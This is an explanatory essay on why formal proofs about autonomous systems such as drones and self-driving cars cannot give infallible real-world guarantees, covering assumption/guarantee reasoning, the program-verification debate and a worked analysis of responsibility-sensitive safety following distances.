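# Why certified autonomous systems cannot have infallible guarantees, and how continued testing can detect faulty formal models

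## What does it mean to certify an autonomous system with the help of a proof?

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as a self-driving car, delivery drone or inspection robot, that chooses its own actions without a person deciding each one. If the system could hurt people, an authority or an independent assessor usually has to certify it before anyone may use it. To certify a system is to weigh the evidence and accept the system for stated uses. The evidence can include test results, an analysis of what might go wrong, records of how engineers built the system and, for some parts of it, a mathematical proof. A proof seems the strongest of these because a correct theorem has no exceptions, but the theorem is about a mathematical description of the system, which can differ from the real system that the certificate covers.

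*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes certification as part of a legal system that also includes regulations and standards. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority uses to try to ensure safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by expert panels, that give guidance on how to show that a product complies. Certification is an independent body's finding that the product does comply, so it is more a legal assessment than a scientific one. In civil aviation, the main route to approval for airborne software is compliance with the DO-178C standard. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include proofs about software. Manufacturers in many industries collect their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that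 a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

An assessor normally approves a system once. The manufacturer lists the hazards, shows how the design deals with each, and submits the evidence; the assessor then approves the design or sends it back. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes the traditional procedure as a single evaluation against a fixed set of assumptions. One of the earliest methods for software, from the late 1980s, already worked this way. Fisher and colleagues recount that testers ran the program on a representative sample of inputs and estimated its mean time to failure as of its release.

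The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has written airworthiness criteria for two drones that call for evidence from tests, which is a different kind of evidence from a proof. A pilot on the ground commands the aircraft by radio, and the criteria call for a design in which the drone automatically carries out a predetermined action if the radio link fails. The manufacturer has to put that action in the flight manual. In the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020) for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone, the agency proposed that the applicant demonstrate by test the capability to regain control after a lost link. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Flirtey F4.5 covers more than lost links. No probable failure may cause a loss of control or containment, and the applicant must demonstrate this by test.

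### A model, a specification and a proof

Suppose the predetermined action is to land. To prove anything about it, engineers first need a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. A common type is the transition system. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that fixes which states can follow which, the initial states, and labels that mark what is true in each state. A toy drone needs only four states: cruising with the link up, hovering with the link down, descending, and landed. A cruising drone either keeps cruising or loses the link and hovers. A hovering drone starts to descend, a descending drone lands, and a landed drone stays landed.

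The engineers also need a specification, a precise statement of what the system has to do or avoid. Linear temporal logic, a standard language for this, adds operators for time to ordinary logic: □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". The landing rule becomes

□(lost ⇒ ◇landed)

or, in words: at every moment, if the link is down, the drone is on the ground then or at some later moment. Formal verification means proving that a model or program meets its specification. Here the proof takes one line. The only way out of hovering leads to descending and the only way out of descending leads to landed, so the drone is down two steps after it loses the link.

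Now let the model include wind. In calm air a descending drone lands at the next step, but a gust can hold it up, so that descending may follow descending. The theorem is now false, because the model contains a run in which gust follows gust for ever and the drone never comes down. Engineers can rescue the theorem by adding a condition, that calm moments keep recurring:

□◇calm ⇒ □(lost ⇒ ◇landed)

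*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) calls this the assumption/guarantee style, a fundamental pattern in specifications in which the system guarantees some properties provided that others hold. The repaired theorem is true, but its guarantee now depends on the weather, and no further proof about the drone will show that the weather meets the assumption.

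Most of this work uses model checking or theorem proving. A model checker explores every possible run of a model and either confirms that the model meets the specification or prints a counterexample, such as the endless sequence of gusts above. It needs little guidance, but realistic models easily grow too large for it. In theorem proving, a person constructs the proof and a program called a proof assistant checks the steps. This takes much more skill, and a failed attempt yields no automatic counterexample, but the method can handle quantities that vary continuously, such as the tilt of an aircraft. In *Verification Framework for Control System Functionality of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Jasim and Veres (2020) used theorem proving to verify the attitude controller of a generic multi-rotor drone, which keeps the aircraft at the right angle, over a defined range of motion. They add that some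 of their methods could run on board to detect when severe weather or a faulty sensor pushes the drone past its limits. Such a program is called a runtime monitor because it checks during operation whether observed behaviour fits the model or a stated limit.

Testing starts from individual runs of the system. Engineers might cut the radio link on two hundred flights and see the drone land each time. They would then know how it behaves in two hundred combinations of wind, height and battery charge. More generally, Fisher and colleagues argue that testing can never verify the absence of bad behaviour, only the partial existence of good behaviour.

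Tests can easily miss a fault that appears only under a particular set of conditions, as a case from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues shows. A self-driving car had three simple parts: a planner that drew its path, a safety system that braked hard when the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited the steering rate at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the slow car could not steer sharply enough and strayed from its path. The safety system then slowed it further, which tightened the steering limit again, and the car could end up stuttering at the corner of an intersection. Analysis traced the fault to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the geometry of the planned paths. An exhaustive search of a model that includes all three parts will find such a fault.

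A proof covers every case in the model. The two hundred flights tested only a few cases, but every flight involved the real radio, battery and air, including any properties of theirs that the engineers had never thought about.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which means proving that the model or program meets the specification, from validation, which means checking against reality that the model and the specification are the right ones.

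The drone's specification would fail validation quickly, because it is satisfied by a drone that never takes off, one that lands a week late, or one that lands on a pedestrian. Fisher and colleagues note that an autonomous air traffic controller can always avoid conflicts between aircraft by grounding them all, unless the specification also sets a minimum of traffic. Requirements can also conflict with each other. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that Singapore's driving handbooks advise drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and forbid them to cross a double white line. A self-driving car behind a badly parked vehicle may have to break one rule or the other.

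Models need validation just as much. In an early example of formal verification of an aircraft's decisions, Webster and colleagues used a model checker to examine whether the control system of an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air that bind human pilots. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), such a result depends on the formal specification matching the intended meaning of the written rules and on the model being a genuine abstraction of the aircraft. If the model is not a genuine abstraction, the result establishes nothing about the aircraft, however careful the checking. A formal model is faulty if it misdescribes the real system or its surroundings in a way that matters to the proved property.

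Engineers can narrow the gap between the model and the machine. Some tools check the program's actual code instead of a separate model of it, and others generate the code from the verified model. Both methods help only with the software, so engineers still have to model things like the wind and the battery, and those models may be wrong.

### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of assumptions in the research literature on computer-controlled physical systems, give this relation an exact form. They use four ingredients:

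- *w*, a real system;
- *e*, the conditions it meets in operation;
- *m*, the model;
- *x*, the materials used in design or verification, such as training data and calibration logs.

An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of the pair (*m*, *x*), and a theorem prover or model checker can establish it without anyone touching a machine. An operational guarantee, *G*, is a falsifiable statement about the pair (*w*, *e*), the deployed system in its real surroundings. An assumption, *A*, is a condition on all four together, *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*), and it has to be something that could turn out true and could turn out false. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the schema is

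(*m*, *x* ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumptions hold, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

For the drone, *m* is the four-state model with gusts and Ĝ is the repaired formula. The materials *x* might include the radio measurements from which engineers set the signal strength that counts as a lost link. The real system *w* is one particular aircraft, and *e* is the place and the weather on the day. *A* combines several conditions: the receiver detects the loss of the link, the autopilot begins to descend, the battery lasts until touchdown, and gusts let up. *G* is the claim that matters to people under the flight path, that this aircraft, here and today, comes down after losing its link.

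No observation of the drone could refute *G*, because "eventually" has no deadline. A drone still in the air after an hour might yet land. To make *G* falsifiable, engineers have to write something like "on the ground within sixty seconds". The model then needs a clock, and the assumption about gusts has to limit how long they can delay the descent.

The right guarantee can also depend on the surroundings. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal may drop out. The engineers wanted the drone to retrace its path and land safely at home. The hazards they considered included collisions with mine infrastructure and, at worst, fire or explosion. A model that assumes the drone can land on any spot below it might be adequate for an empty field but would be faulty in a mine tunnel, even though the theorem proved about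 the model would still be true.

If one of the proof's assumptions is false, the proof gives no reason to expect the drone to land safely. It may still land safely, either by luck or because the assumption was stricter than necessary.

### Why autonomous systems strain the scheme

A proof about a conventional industrial control system also rests on assumptions about sensors and motors, but the system's engineers largely know where it will run and can write the conditions down. Fisher and colleagues observe that current certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that people can identify in advance and that will not change over the system's lifetime. Each of these assumptions is harder to justify for an autonomous system.

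A delivery drone or a self-driving car works in open surroundings, where it meets people, animals, roadworks and other machines in combinations that nobody has listed. Certifiers can limit this problem by restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (such as roads, speeds and weather) that engineers designed the system for. They cannot remove the problem, because unexpected situations occur even in a quiet suburb.

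Many autonomous systems also contain components that learn their behaviour from data. Suppose the drone uses a camera and a neural network to pick its landing spot. Its specification now needs a formal definition of "a safe landing site", which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a requirement that becomes precise only once its context is spelled out. *A* has to include the condition that the network detects any people who are present. It may also include the assumption that observations in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the training and calibration data, which snow could break. Li and colleagues single out this assumption because it involves all four ingredients at once. Zheng and colleagues point out that if perception misses a pedestrian, the later reasoning can be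 formally correct but rest on a wrong model of the world.

A manufacturer may also update the system by replacing the network, or the system may keep learning in service. Fisher and colleagues note that if it keeps learning, engineers are unsure even how it will behave. The old theorem remains true of the old model, but *w* has changed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that certification based solely on a snapshot taken before deployment is poorly suited to such systems. Ufuk Topcu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin whom Levy quotes, makes the same criticism and adds that the contexts of use also change.

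### The claim

Topcu also wrote *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023) with Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr and David Danks. They propose that certifiers repeatedly revise the permitted pairs of use and context as they learn more from testing and modelling. In a footnote, they concede that certifiers cannot demand infallible guarantees, but maintain that continued testing and monitoring, both during development and after approval, can detect incorrect formal models.

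The footnote makes two claims that need different support. One is that no guarantee is infallible, which is close to a point of logic. A proof can establish Ĝ, but *G* also depends on *A*, and *A* is partly about wind, radios and people. Even with better mathematics, we can be no more confident in the operational guarantee that rests on the proof than we are in the assumptions.

Whether continued testing can detect incorrect models depends partly on logic and partly on fact. Suppose a correct theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a drone will land within sixty seconds. If the drone is still in the air after that, at least one assumption was false on that flight. Whether tests will ever produce such a flight is a factual question. Someone has to fly in the conditions where the assumption fails, and the failure has to leave a trace that someone records. The failure also has to be common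 enough to occur in the number of flights people can afford. Someone could therefore accept that guarantees are fallible and still doubt that testing will find the errors that matter most, since those may be very rare.

Elsewhere in the article, the four authors are more hopeful and expect enough testing to eventually produce a model accurate enough to assure everyone concerned. Their claim in the footnote is weaker. An error found in testing shows that the model is faulty, but a long run of tests without an error does not show that it is accurate.

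## Why can a correct proof not give an infallible guarantee?

The argument that no guarantee about a real machine can be infallible has four steps. As before, Ĝ is a property of the model, *G* is the corresponding claim about the deployed system, and *A* is the set of assumptions connecting them.

1. A correct proof establishes Ĝ.
2. Ĝ gives us a reason to believe *G* only if *A* is true.
3. *A* includes at least one empirical claim, meaning a claim whose truth depends on how the world happens to be.
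4. Nobody can make an empirical claim certain. Observation leaves room for error, and any proof of the claim has to start from some other empirical claim.

It follows that a proof cannot make *G* certain.

Step 1 is true by stipulation because the question assumes a correct proof, but people can be wrong about whether they have one. John McCarthy's 1989 draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification* lists what can still go wrong with a verified program. The machine may break down, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler may be incorrect, the proof checker may have a bug, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Only the bug in the proof checker casts doubt on step 1. A wrong specification means that the engineers proved the wrong Ĝ. The other items belong to *A* as part of the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, compilers and tools that engineers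 assume to be correct.

Step 2 has an exception for guarantees that are true whatever happens. Peter Ladkin points out in *Fetzer* (2019), a post to a mailing list on system safety, that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that a specification can be logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets such a specification, and the proof takes one line. For example, "the drone has landed or it has not" is an infallible guarantee that needs no assumption about the wind, but it is useless for safety because it doesn't rule out any accident. The argument therefore applies only to guarantees that rule something out, which is why the definition of *G* requires a falsifiable statement.

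For step 3, take the model of a car approaching a stop sign in Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The car starts at a speed *v* and a distance *d* from the sign such that

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

where *b* is the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. The controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop in time after the next control interval. The theorem is that the car never passes the sign, however long it drives and however many decisions the controller makes. At 10 metres per second, with *b* equal to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the road is wet and the real deceleration is only 4, it needs 12.5 metres. A car that began to brake 10 metres from the sign would stop two and a half metres beyond it, having obeyed the verified rule throughout.

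Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind such proofs that fail in real autonomous systems. The first is that the system already has the relevant facts in symbolic form, such as the position of the sign, which a real car has to find in camera images. The second is that designers have a complete model of what every agent might do, including other drivers. The third is that their model of motion predicts the effects of those actions accurately enough. All three assumptions are empirical. Some other assumptions in the literature are purely mathematical, such as a limit on how sharply a neural network's output can change with its input. Engineers can sometimes compute such a limit from the network's weights, but they still have to assume that the car's computer runs that network correctly.

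### Proving the assumptions

Engineers could try to prove the assumption about the brakes. On a level road, a car that brakes with all its wheels can decelerate at up to 9.8 metres per second squared times the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the road. If the brakes are sound, a coefficient of 0.51 or more is enough for a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. This derivation is correct, but it replaces one assumption with several: the coefficient, the slope of the road and the state of the brakes. The coefficient depends on the tread, the temperature and the water on the surface, and a model of those would have assumptions of its own. However many models engineers add, they still have to assume that the last one matches the physical world.

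Such a step is worthwhile only if the new assumptions are easier to check than the old one. Here they probably are not, because a brake test measures the deceleration directly.

In practice the regress stops where somebody measures, inspects or enforces something instead of proving it. McCarthy discusses the version of the regress in which one program verifies another and a third has to verify the verifier. He answers that a proof checker is a single program, so a great deal of human scrutiny can be worthwhile if many people will use it. The checker can also check proofs about itself. He concedes that this is inconclusive in principle, but he thinks its bugs are unlikely to be the kind that would make it wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness.

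The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof covering all its functions, stops the regress with tests. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Lawrence Paulson (2025) recalls asking his colleague Gerwin Klein what was left to test. Klein's list included code the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and how the kernel works with the software around it. The team also tests verified code to confirm that its interface is what people intended.

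### Two other limits: undecidability and finite testing

Some people doubt proofs about software for a different reason. David Crocker (2019), replying in the *Fetzer* thread, reports that several people have told him that the halting problem shows that nobody can prove software correct. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

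The proof shows that any algorithm for deciding the property could also be used to decide whether a program halts. Suppose that a program that never stops lacks the property, and let R be a program that has it. (If programs that never stop have the property, the same argument works with its negation.) Given any program P and an input, we can construct a program Q that first runs P on that input and then behaves exactly like R. If P stops, Q computes what R computes and so has the property. If P runs forever, so does Q, and Q lacks the property. An algorithm that could always classify Q could therefore always determine whether P stops on that input, which is impossible.

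This theorem rules out a universal verifier, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. A student can prove in one line, for example, that a program which adds one to its input does so. Verification tools work within the theorem's limit by sometimes giving no answer, relying on human help, or accepting only restricted models, such as the four-state drone. A model checker will always reach an answer about that model because it has finitely many states, yet the guarantee about the real drone is still fallible. Even a device that could decide every question about every program could not determine how wet the road is.

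The other limit is that tests sample only some cases, which is a reason to want a proof. This is a problem for a verified system only when engineers test the proof's assumptions, because they can't try every road and weather condition.

### What researchers assume

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 to find out what proofs about physical systems depend on. Of these, 43 were on verification, 36 on control, and 25 on runtime assurance (methods that check or enforce safety during operation). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, leaving out assumptions that nothing could falsify, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they grouped into four categories. Because an assumption could carry several tags, the shares below are of the 637 tags assigned, not the 423 assumptions.

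| Category | What the assumptions concern | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | How the model simplifies the system, where it is accurate, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Surroundings, human behaviour, faults, simulators and other outside tools | 19.0% |
| Physical | Laws of motion, limits of motors and brakes, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensors and perception | 8.5% |

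The most common tag (35.5%) is for the mathematical form of the model, and the second most common (14.3%) is for the model's accuracy. Safety is the most common kind of guarantee.

The small share for sensors and perception is a worry because a safe controller can still cause a crash if an obstacle goes undetected. Li and colleagues found that assumptions about perception make up less of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees. Many analyses seem to assume accurate sensing without saying so. But the survey also cites a paper by Yang and Ozay whose safety proof explicitly assumes that sensor readings drop out only in a limited pattern, for example at most *k* missing in any *m* consecutive readings. An engineer can check that against a log. Explicit assumptions about neural networks are rarer than one would expect given how many systems contain such networks. Most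 papers treat the network as a mathematical function like any other, so if the guarantee fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible.

These figures describe what researchers write down, which may differ from what manufacturers check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that page limits may explain some of the omissions and that their choice of papers probably under-represents work on perception. They also labelled the assumptions by hand, and may have labelled some assumptions about sensing or neural networks as assumptions about the form of the model. We therefore put little weight on the exact percentages. The finding that published safety proofs often leave the sensing conditions unstated seems more robust, though it also comes from one team's reading of one sample.

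### How small doubts add up

Suppose that a guarantee depends on twenty assumptions and that each is 99% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.82. If they are not independent, a rule called Boole's inequality still gives a minimum. The probability that at least one assumption fails is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities of failure:

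P(all hold) ≥ 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80

The minimum occurs when no two assumptions ever fail together. At the other extreme, if all twenty only ever fail together, for example because of heavy snow, the probability that all hold is 0.99. To be 99% sure of all twenty without knowing how their failures are related, engineers would need to be 99.95% sure of each.

The papers in the survey state about four assumptions each on average. If each assumption had a 99% chance of holding, all four would hold with a probability of at least 0.96. A deployed car is likely to need many more assumptions, because it combines perception, planning and control, and a proof about one of these assumes that the others work correctly.

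The 0.80 is also a minimum for *G*, because the car may stay safe even when an assumption fails. But the calculation includes only the listed assumptions. If the guarantee also depends on something nobody thought of, the true figure could be much lower.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers put the uncertainty into the guarantee itself:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the process of collecting data before deployment and Ω is the range of runs that chance might produce in operation. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula means that if engineers repeated the data collection many times, in at least 95% of the repetitions the guarantee would hold on at least 99% of runs. This is more accurate than simply calling the system "safe", but it still depends on assumptions about where the data and the runs come from.

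### The debate over program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers debated this question long before there were self-driving cars. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use the result, exposing errors in the process. They argued that nobody would do this for a program's verification, which is long, shallow and dull, and concluded that verification could not increase anyone's confidence in a program. They also thought it impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real-world task.

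That part of their case attacks step 1, whether we can know that a proof is correct, and software that checks proofs has largely answered it. The verification of seL4 is hard to reconcile with their claim of impossibility. Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, replied in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year. He later wrote that the paper contrasted a reasonable engineering approach that ignored verification with a view of verification that only its most naive proponents held, though he added that there were quite a few of those.

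Another argument by De Millo and colleagues has held up better. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so someone has to take an informal step from one to the other. They imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the code is provably correct, but not how dependable it is, within what limits it works or what happens beyond them. They feared that such a stamp would lead designers to remove safeguards. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

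*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) uses a false alarm to examine the relation between a model and the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped, because the program did what its model required and the model left out the moon. A calculation with twenty probabilities would probably not have helped either, because it would also have left out the moon.

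Smith argues that a "proof of correctness" shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. His example is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the programmer rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith says that mathematicians have a good theory of how programs relate to models, but none of how models relate to the world. He adds that simulations do not fill this gap, because they are also built from models. If the model used in a proof is wrong about friction, for example, testing in a simulator that makes the same mistake will never reveal it.

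In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that algorithms can be objects of proof because they are logical structures, but programs cannot because they are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers called the article ill-informed and dangerous. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees. In a reply printed with their letter, Fetzer cited the computer scientist Tony Hoare as a counterexample. He also denied having called verification useless, saying only that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

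Hoare wrote in 1969 that people could in principle find out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. His sentence included the qualification "in any given environment", which some quotations omitted during the dispute, including one by the logician Jon Barwise in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). When a reader complained, Barwise answered that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical object that stands for them. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the proof is impossible, but if it means the mathematical object, the proof is possible and its usefulness depends on how well that object models the surroundings.

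We find Barwise's treatment the most helpful of the group. He diagnoses a "Fallacy of Identification", the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models, and he regards program verification as ordinary applied mathematics. On his view, a theorem about a program is as trustworthy as the model is accurate, and models of computers are unusually accurate because people built computers and understand how they work. He therefore rejects Fetzer's pessimism about programs. He is much less comfortable about whole computer systems, because they also require a model of their users and surroundings, which he thinks is far harder to produce than a model of the computer or even the solar system.

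McCarthy draws a similar distinction using a program that helps control airport landings. One specification is that the program clears an aircraft to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. This specification relates only the program's outputs to its inputs, so whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether pilots obey, and whether any aircraft nearby are not using the system. McCarthy says one could prove this too, given a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. But the proof would hold only within the theory, so someone would still have to check the theory against real pilots.

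### The case for proof

In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) write that "logical proofs never go wrong" and consider this a major advantage over accident statistics and scenario tests. They work with responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules. Each rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum distance to the car in front, with a response for when the condition no longer holds. They prove a lemma that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the rules, but they assume without proof that the vehicles do comply.

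The remark about proofs applies to the lemma. Haydon and colleagues recognise that a false assumption would threaten the proof's value, but they argue that it is realistic to assume cars and pedestrians will follow the rules. The rules for cars are simple enough to write into contracts and standards, and an onboard supervisory system can force a car to obey them. The rules for pedestrians are mild, such as not jumping onto a motorway, and are already enforced by law and custom.

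This is a good way to organise the problem, and enforcement can make an assumption much more likely to be true. But the method deliberately counts the internal workings of each vehicle as part of "compliance", so that one assumption includes working sensors, correct software and adequate brakes. The rule also has to suit the situation. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that a simulated car drove dangerously at an intersection while protected by a software library of these rules. The lemma for one-way traffic was correct, but by their account the library had essentially applied the one-way rule at the intersection.

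Fulton and colleagues add a practical reason to keep using proofs. They argue that using statistics alone to show that self-driving cars are safe would take an unrealistic amount of driving, and that even a slight modification would mean starting again. The argument against infallibility does not weaken this reason, because a proof can remove whole classes of error without removing every error.

### Is the conclusion trivial?

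One might object that all empirical knowledge is fallible, so proofs about drones shouldn't be criticized for falling short of certainty. Paulson comes close to this view. He notes that physicists also prove theorems about models and cannot rule out that nature will behave differently tomorrow, yet Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification lets us stop testing completely.

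The conclusion that a correct proof cannot give an infallible guarantee is close to trivial when stated on its own, and we do not claim it as a discovery. But some people did believe otherwise. McCarthy, who supported verification, described the field's goal as eliminating the testing of programs on cases. The designers of Euclid went further and left a safeguard out of the language.

The general fallibility of knowledge also doesn't help an assessor decide what to check, because it applies equally to the arithmetic of the control software and to the behaviour of a child near a parked van. The conditional form of the theorem is more useful because it separates what the proof has settled from what it has not and, if the engineers have done their work well, identifies the conditions that still need evidence. Two systems with equally correct proofs can deserve very different levels of trust,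 depending on the evidence for their assumptions. For each assumption, an assessor can ask who checked it, how, and in what conditions. For sensing and perception, the survey by Li and colleagues suggests that the assessor may first have to ask what the assumption is.

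## What does a proof of safe following distance leave open?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the set of driving rules that Haydon and colleagues work with, comes from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) acknowledge that absolute safety is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it. They aim instead to guarantee that a self-driving car is never to blame for a crash, and they turn five common-sense driving rules into mathematics. One of these, not to hit someone from behind, has a proof short enough to work through in full.

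Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither ever reverses. The gap between them is safe if the follower could still stop without a collision after the leader brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)}

where:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, the follower;
- v_f is the speed of the front car, the leader;
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the follower starts to brake;
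- a is the most that the follower might accelerate during that delay;
- b_min is the least deceleration that the follower will achieve once it brakes;
- b_max is the hardest braking that the follower has to expect from the leader.

The labels "min" and "max" refer to different cars, which matters later.

As in the earlier stop-sign example, a car that brakes at a rate b from a speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The formula uses this expression twice, once for each car. In the worst case, the follower is accelerating when the leader brakes and keeps accelerating until the response time is over. The first two terms give the distance it covers in that time, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has then reached. The last term subtracts the leader's stopping distance, because the leader also moves forward while it brakes. If the result is negative, the formula returns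 zero.

The proof also needs a rule for how the follower behaves. Whenever the gap is smaller than d_min, the situation is dangerous and the follower must make the "proper response", which is to brake at b_min or harder, starting within time ρ, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A crash could only happen after the gap went from safe to dangerous. From that moment, the follower makes the proper response and the leader brakes no harder than b_max. The definition of d_min makes the gap large enough for this case, so the cars cannot crash before the gap is safe again or the follower stops. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous, so the guarantee holds however long the two cars drive.

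### A gap of 38.8 metres

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when one puts realistic numbers into this formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed one of the three. In one of their cases both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. The follower responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 0.3 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared) and can brake at 0.5 g or more. The leader brakes at no more than 0.7 g. The calculation goes as follows:

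- During the response time the follower covers 12.5 + 0.37 = 12.87 metres and speeds up to 26.47 metres per second.
- Braking from that speed at 0.5 g takes another 71.43 metres.
- The leader, braking from 25 metres per second at 0.7 g, stops in 45.51 metres.
- The gap has to be at least 12.87 + 71.43 − 45.51 = 38.79 metres.

A gap of 38.8 metres is about a second and a half of driving, somewhat less than the two-second rule of thumb. The calculated gap depends heavily on the two braking rates. The table shows some of the distances Koopman and colleagues calculated, with the speeds, response time and acceleration unchanged.

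| Leader brakes at no more than | Follower brakes at 0.05 g or more | 0.1 g | 0.3 g | 0.5 g | 0.6 g | 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 g | 621.0 m | 263.8 m | 25.7 m | 2.9 m | 2.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.5 g | 663.5 m | 306.3 m | 68.2 m | 20.6 m | 8.8 m | 2.6 m |
| 0.7 g | 681.7 m | 324.5 m | 86.4 m | 38.8 m | 26.9 m | 5.3 m |
| 1 g | 695.3 m | 338.2 m | 100.1 m | 52.4 m | 40.5 m | 16.7 m |
| No limit | 727.2 m | 370.0 m | 131.9 m | 84.3 m | 72.4 m | 48.6 m |

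A manufacturer that wanted one following distance for all conditions would have to use the worst cell, 727 metres. If every car is five metres long and keeps that gap at 25 metres per second, a lane carries about 120 cars an hour, compared with about 2,050 at gaps of 38.8 metres. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap. Koopman and colleagues use "permissiveness" to mean a system's freedom to operate within its safety limits, and they doubt anyone would want a car with so little of it.

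The bottom row corresponds to a leader that stops dead, so the last term of the formula vanishes. Discussing this extreme, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a large b_max makes the model match reality more often but makes the car so defensive that normal traffic becomes impossible. They conclude that regulators should set the parameters to reasonable values, because the parameters define what one driver may assume about another. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but a legal limit does not change how hard a car can brake. If the rules set b_max at 0.7 g and the car in front brakes at 1 g, the follower in the worked case needs 52.4 metres and has 38.8. It may crash without breaking a rule or contradicting the theorem.

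### A collision in the middle of braking

While they were calculating the table and modelling the manoeuvre in a simulation program, Koopman and colleagues found cases in which the original formula gives too small a distance. Suppose the follower can brake at 0.6 g and the leader at only 0.3 g, as might happen behind a vehicle with poor brakes. The formula gives

12.87 + 59.53 − 106.18 = −33.8 metres

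and therefore returns zero. According to this result, the follower could drive at 90 kilometres per hour with its bumper touching the car in front. It would indeed come to rest 33.8 metres behind the leader, if it could get there.

During the half-second response time, the leader slows by 1.47 metres per second and the follower speeds up by the same amount. The follower has then gained 0.74 metres on the leader and is travelling 2.94 metres per second faster. It now brakes harder than the leader, but takes another second to match the leader's speed and gains another 1.47 metres in that time. The gap therefore shrinks by 2.2 metres in total before it begins to grow. If the cars started closer than that, in the equations the follower would pass through the leader and drop back behind it, whereas real cars would crash.

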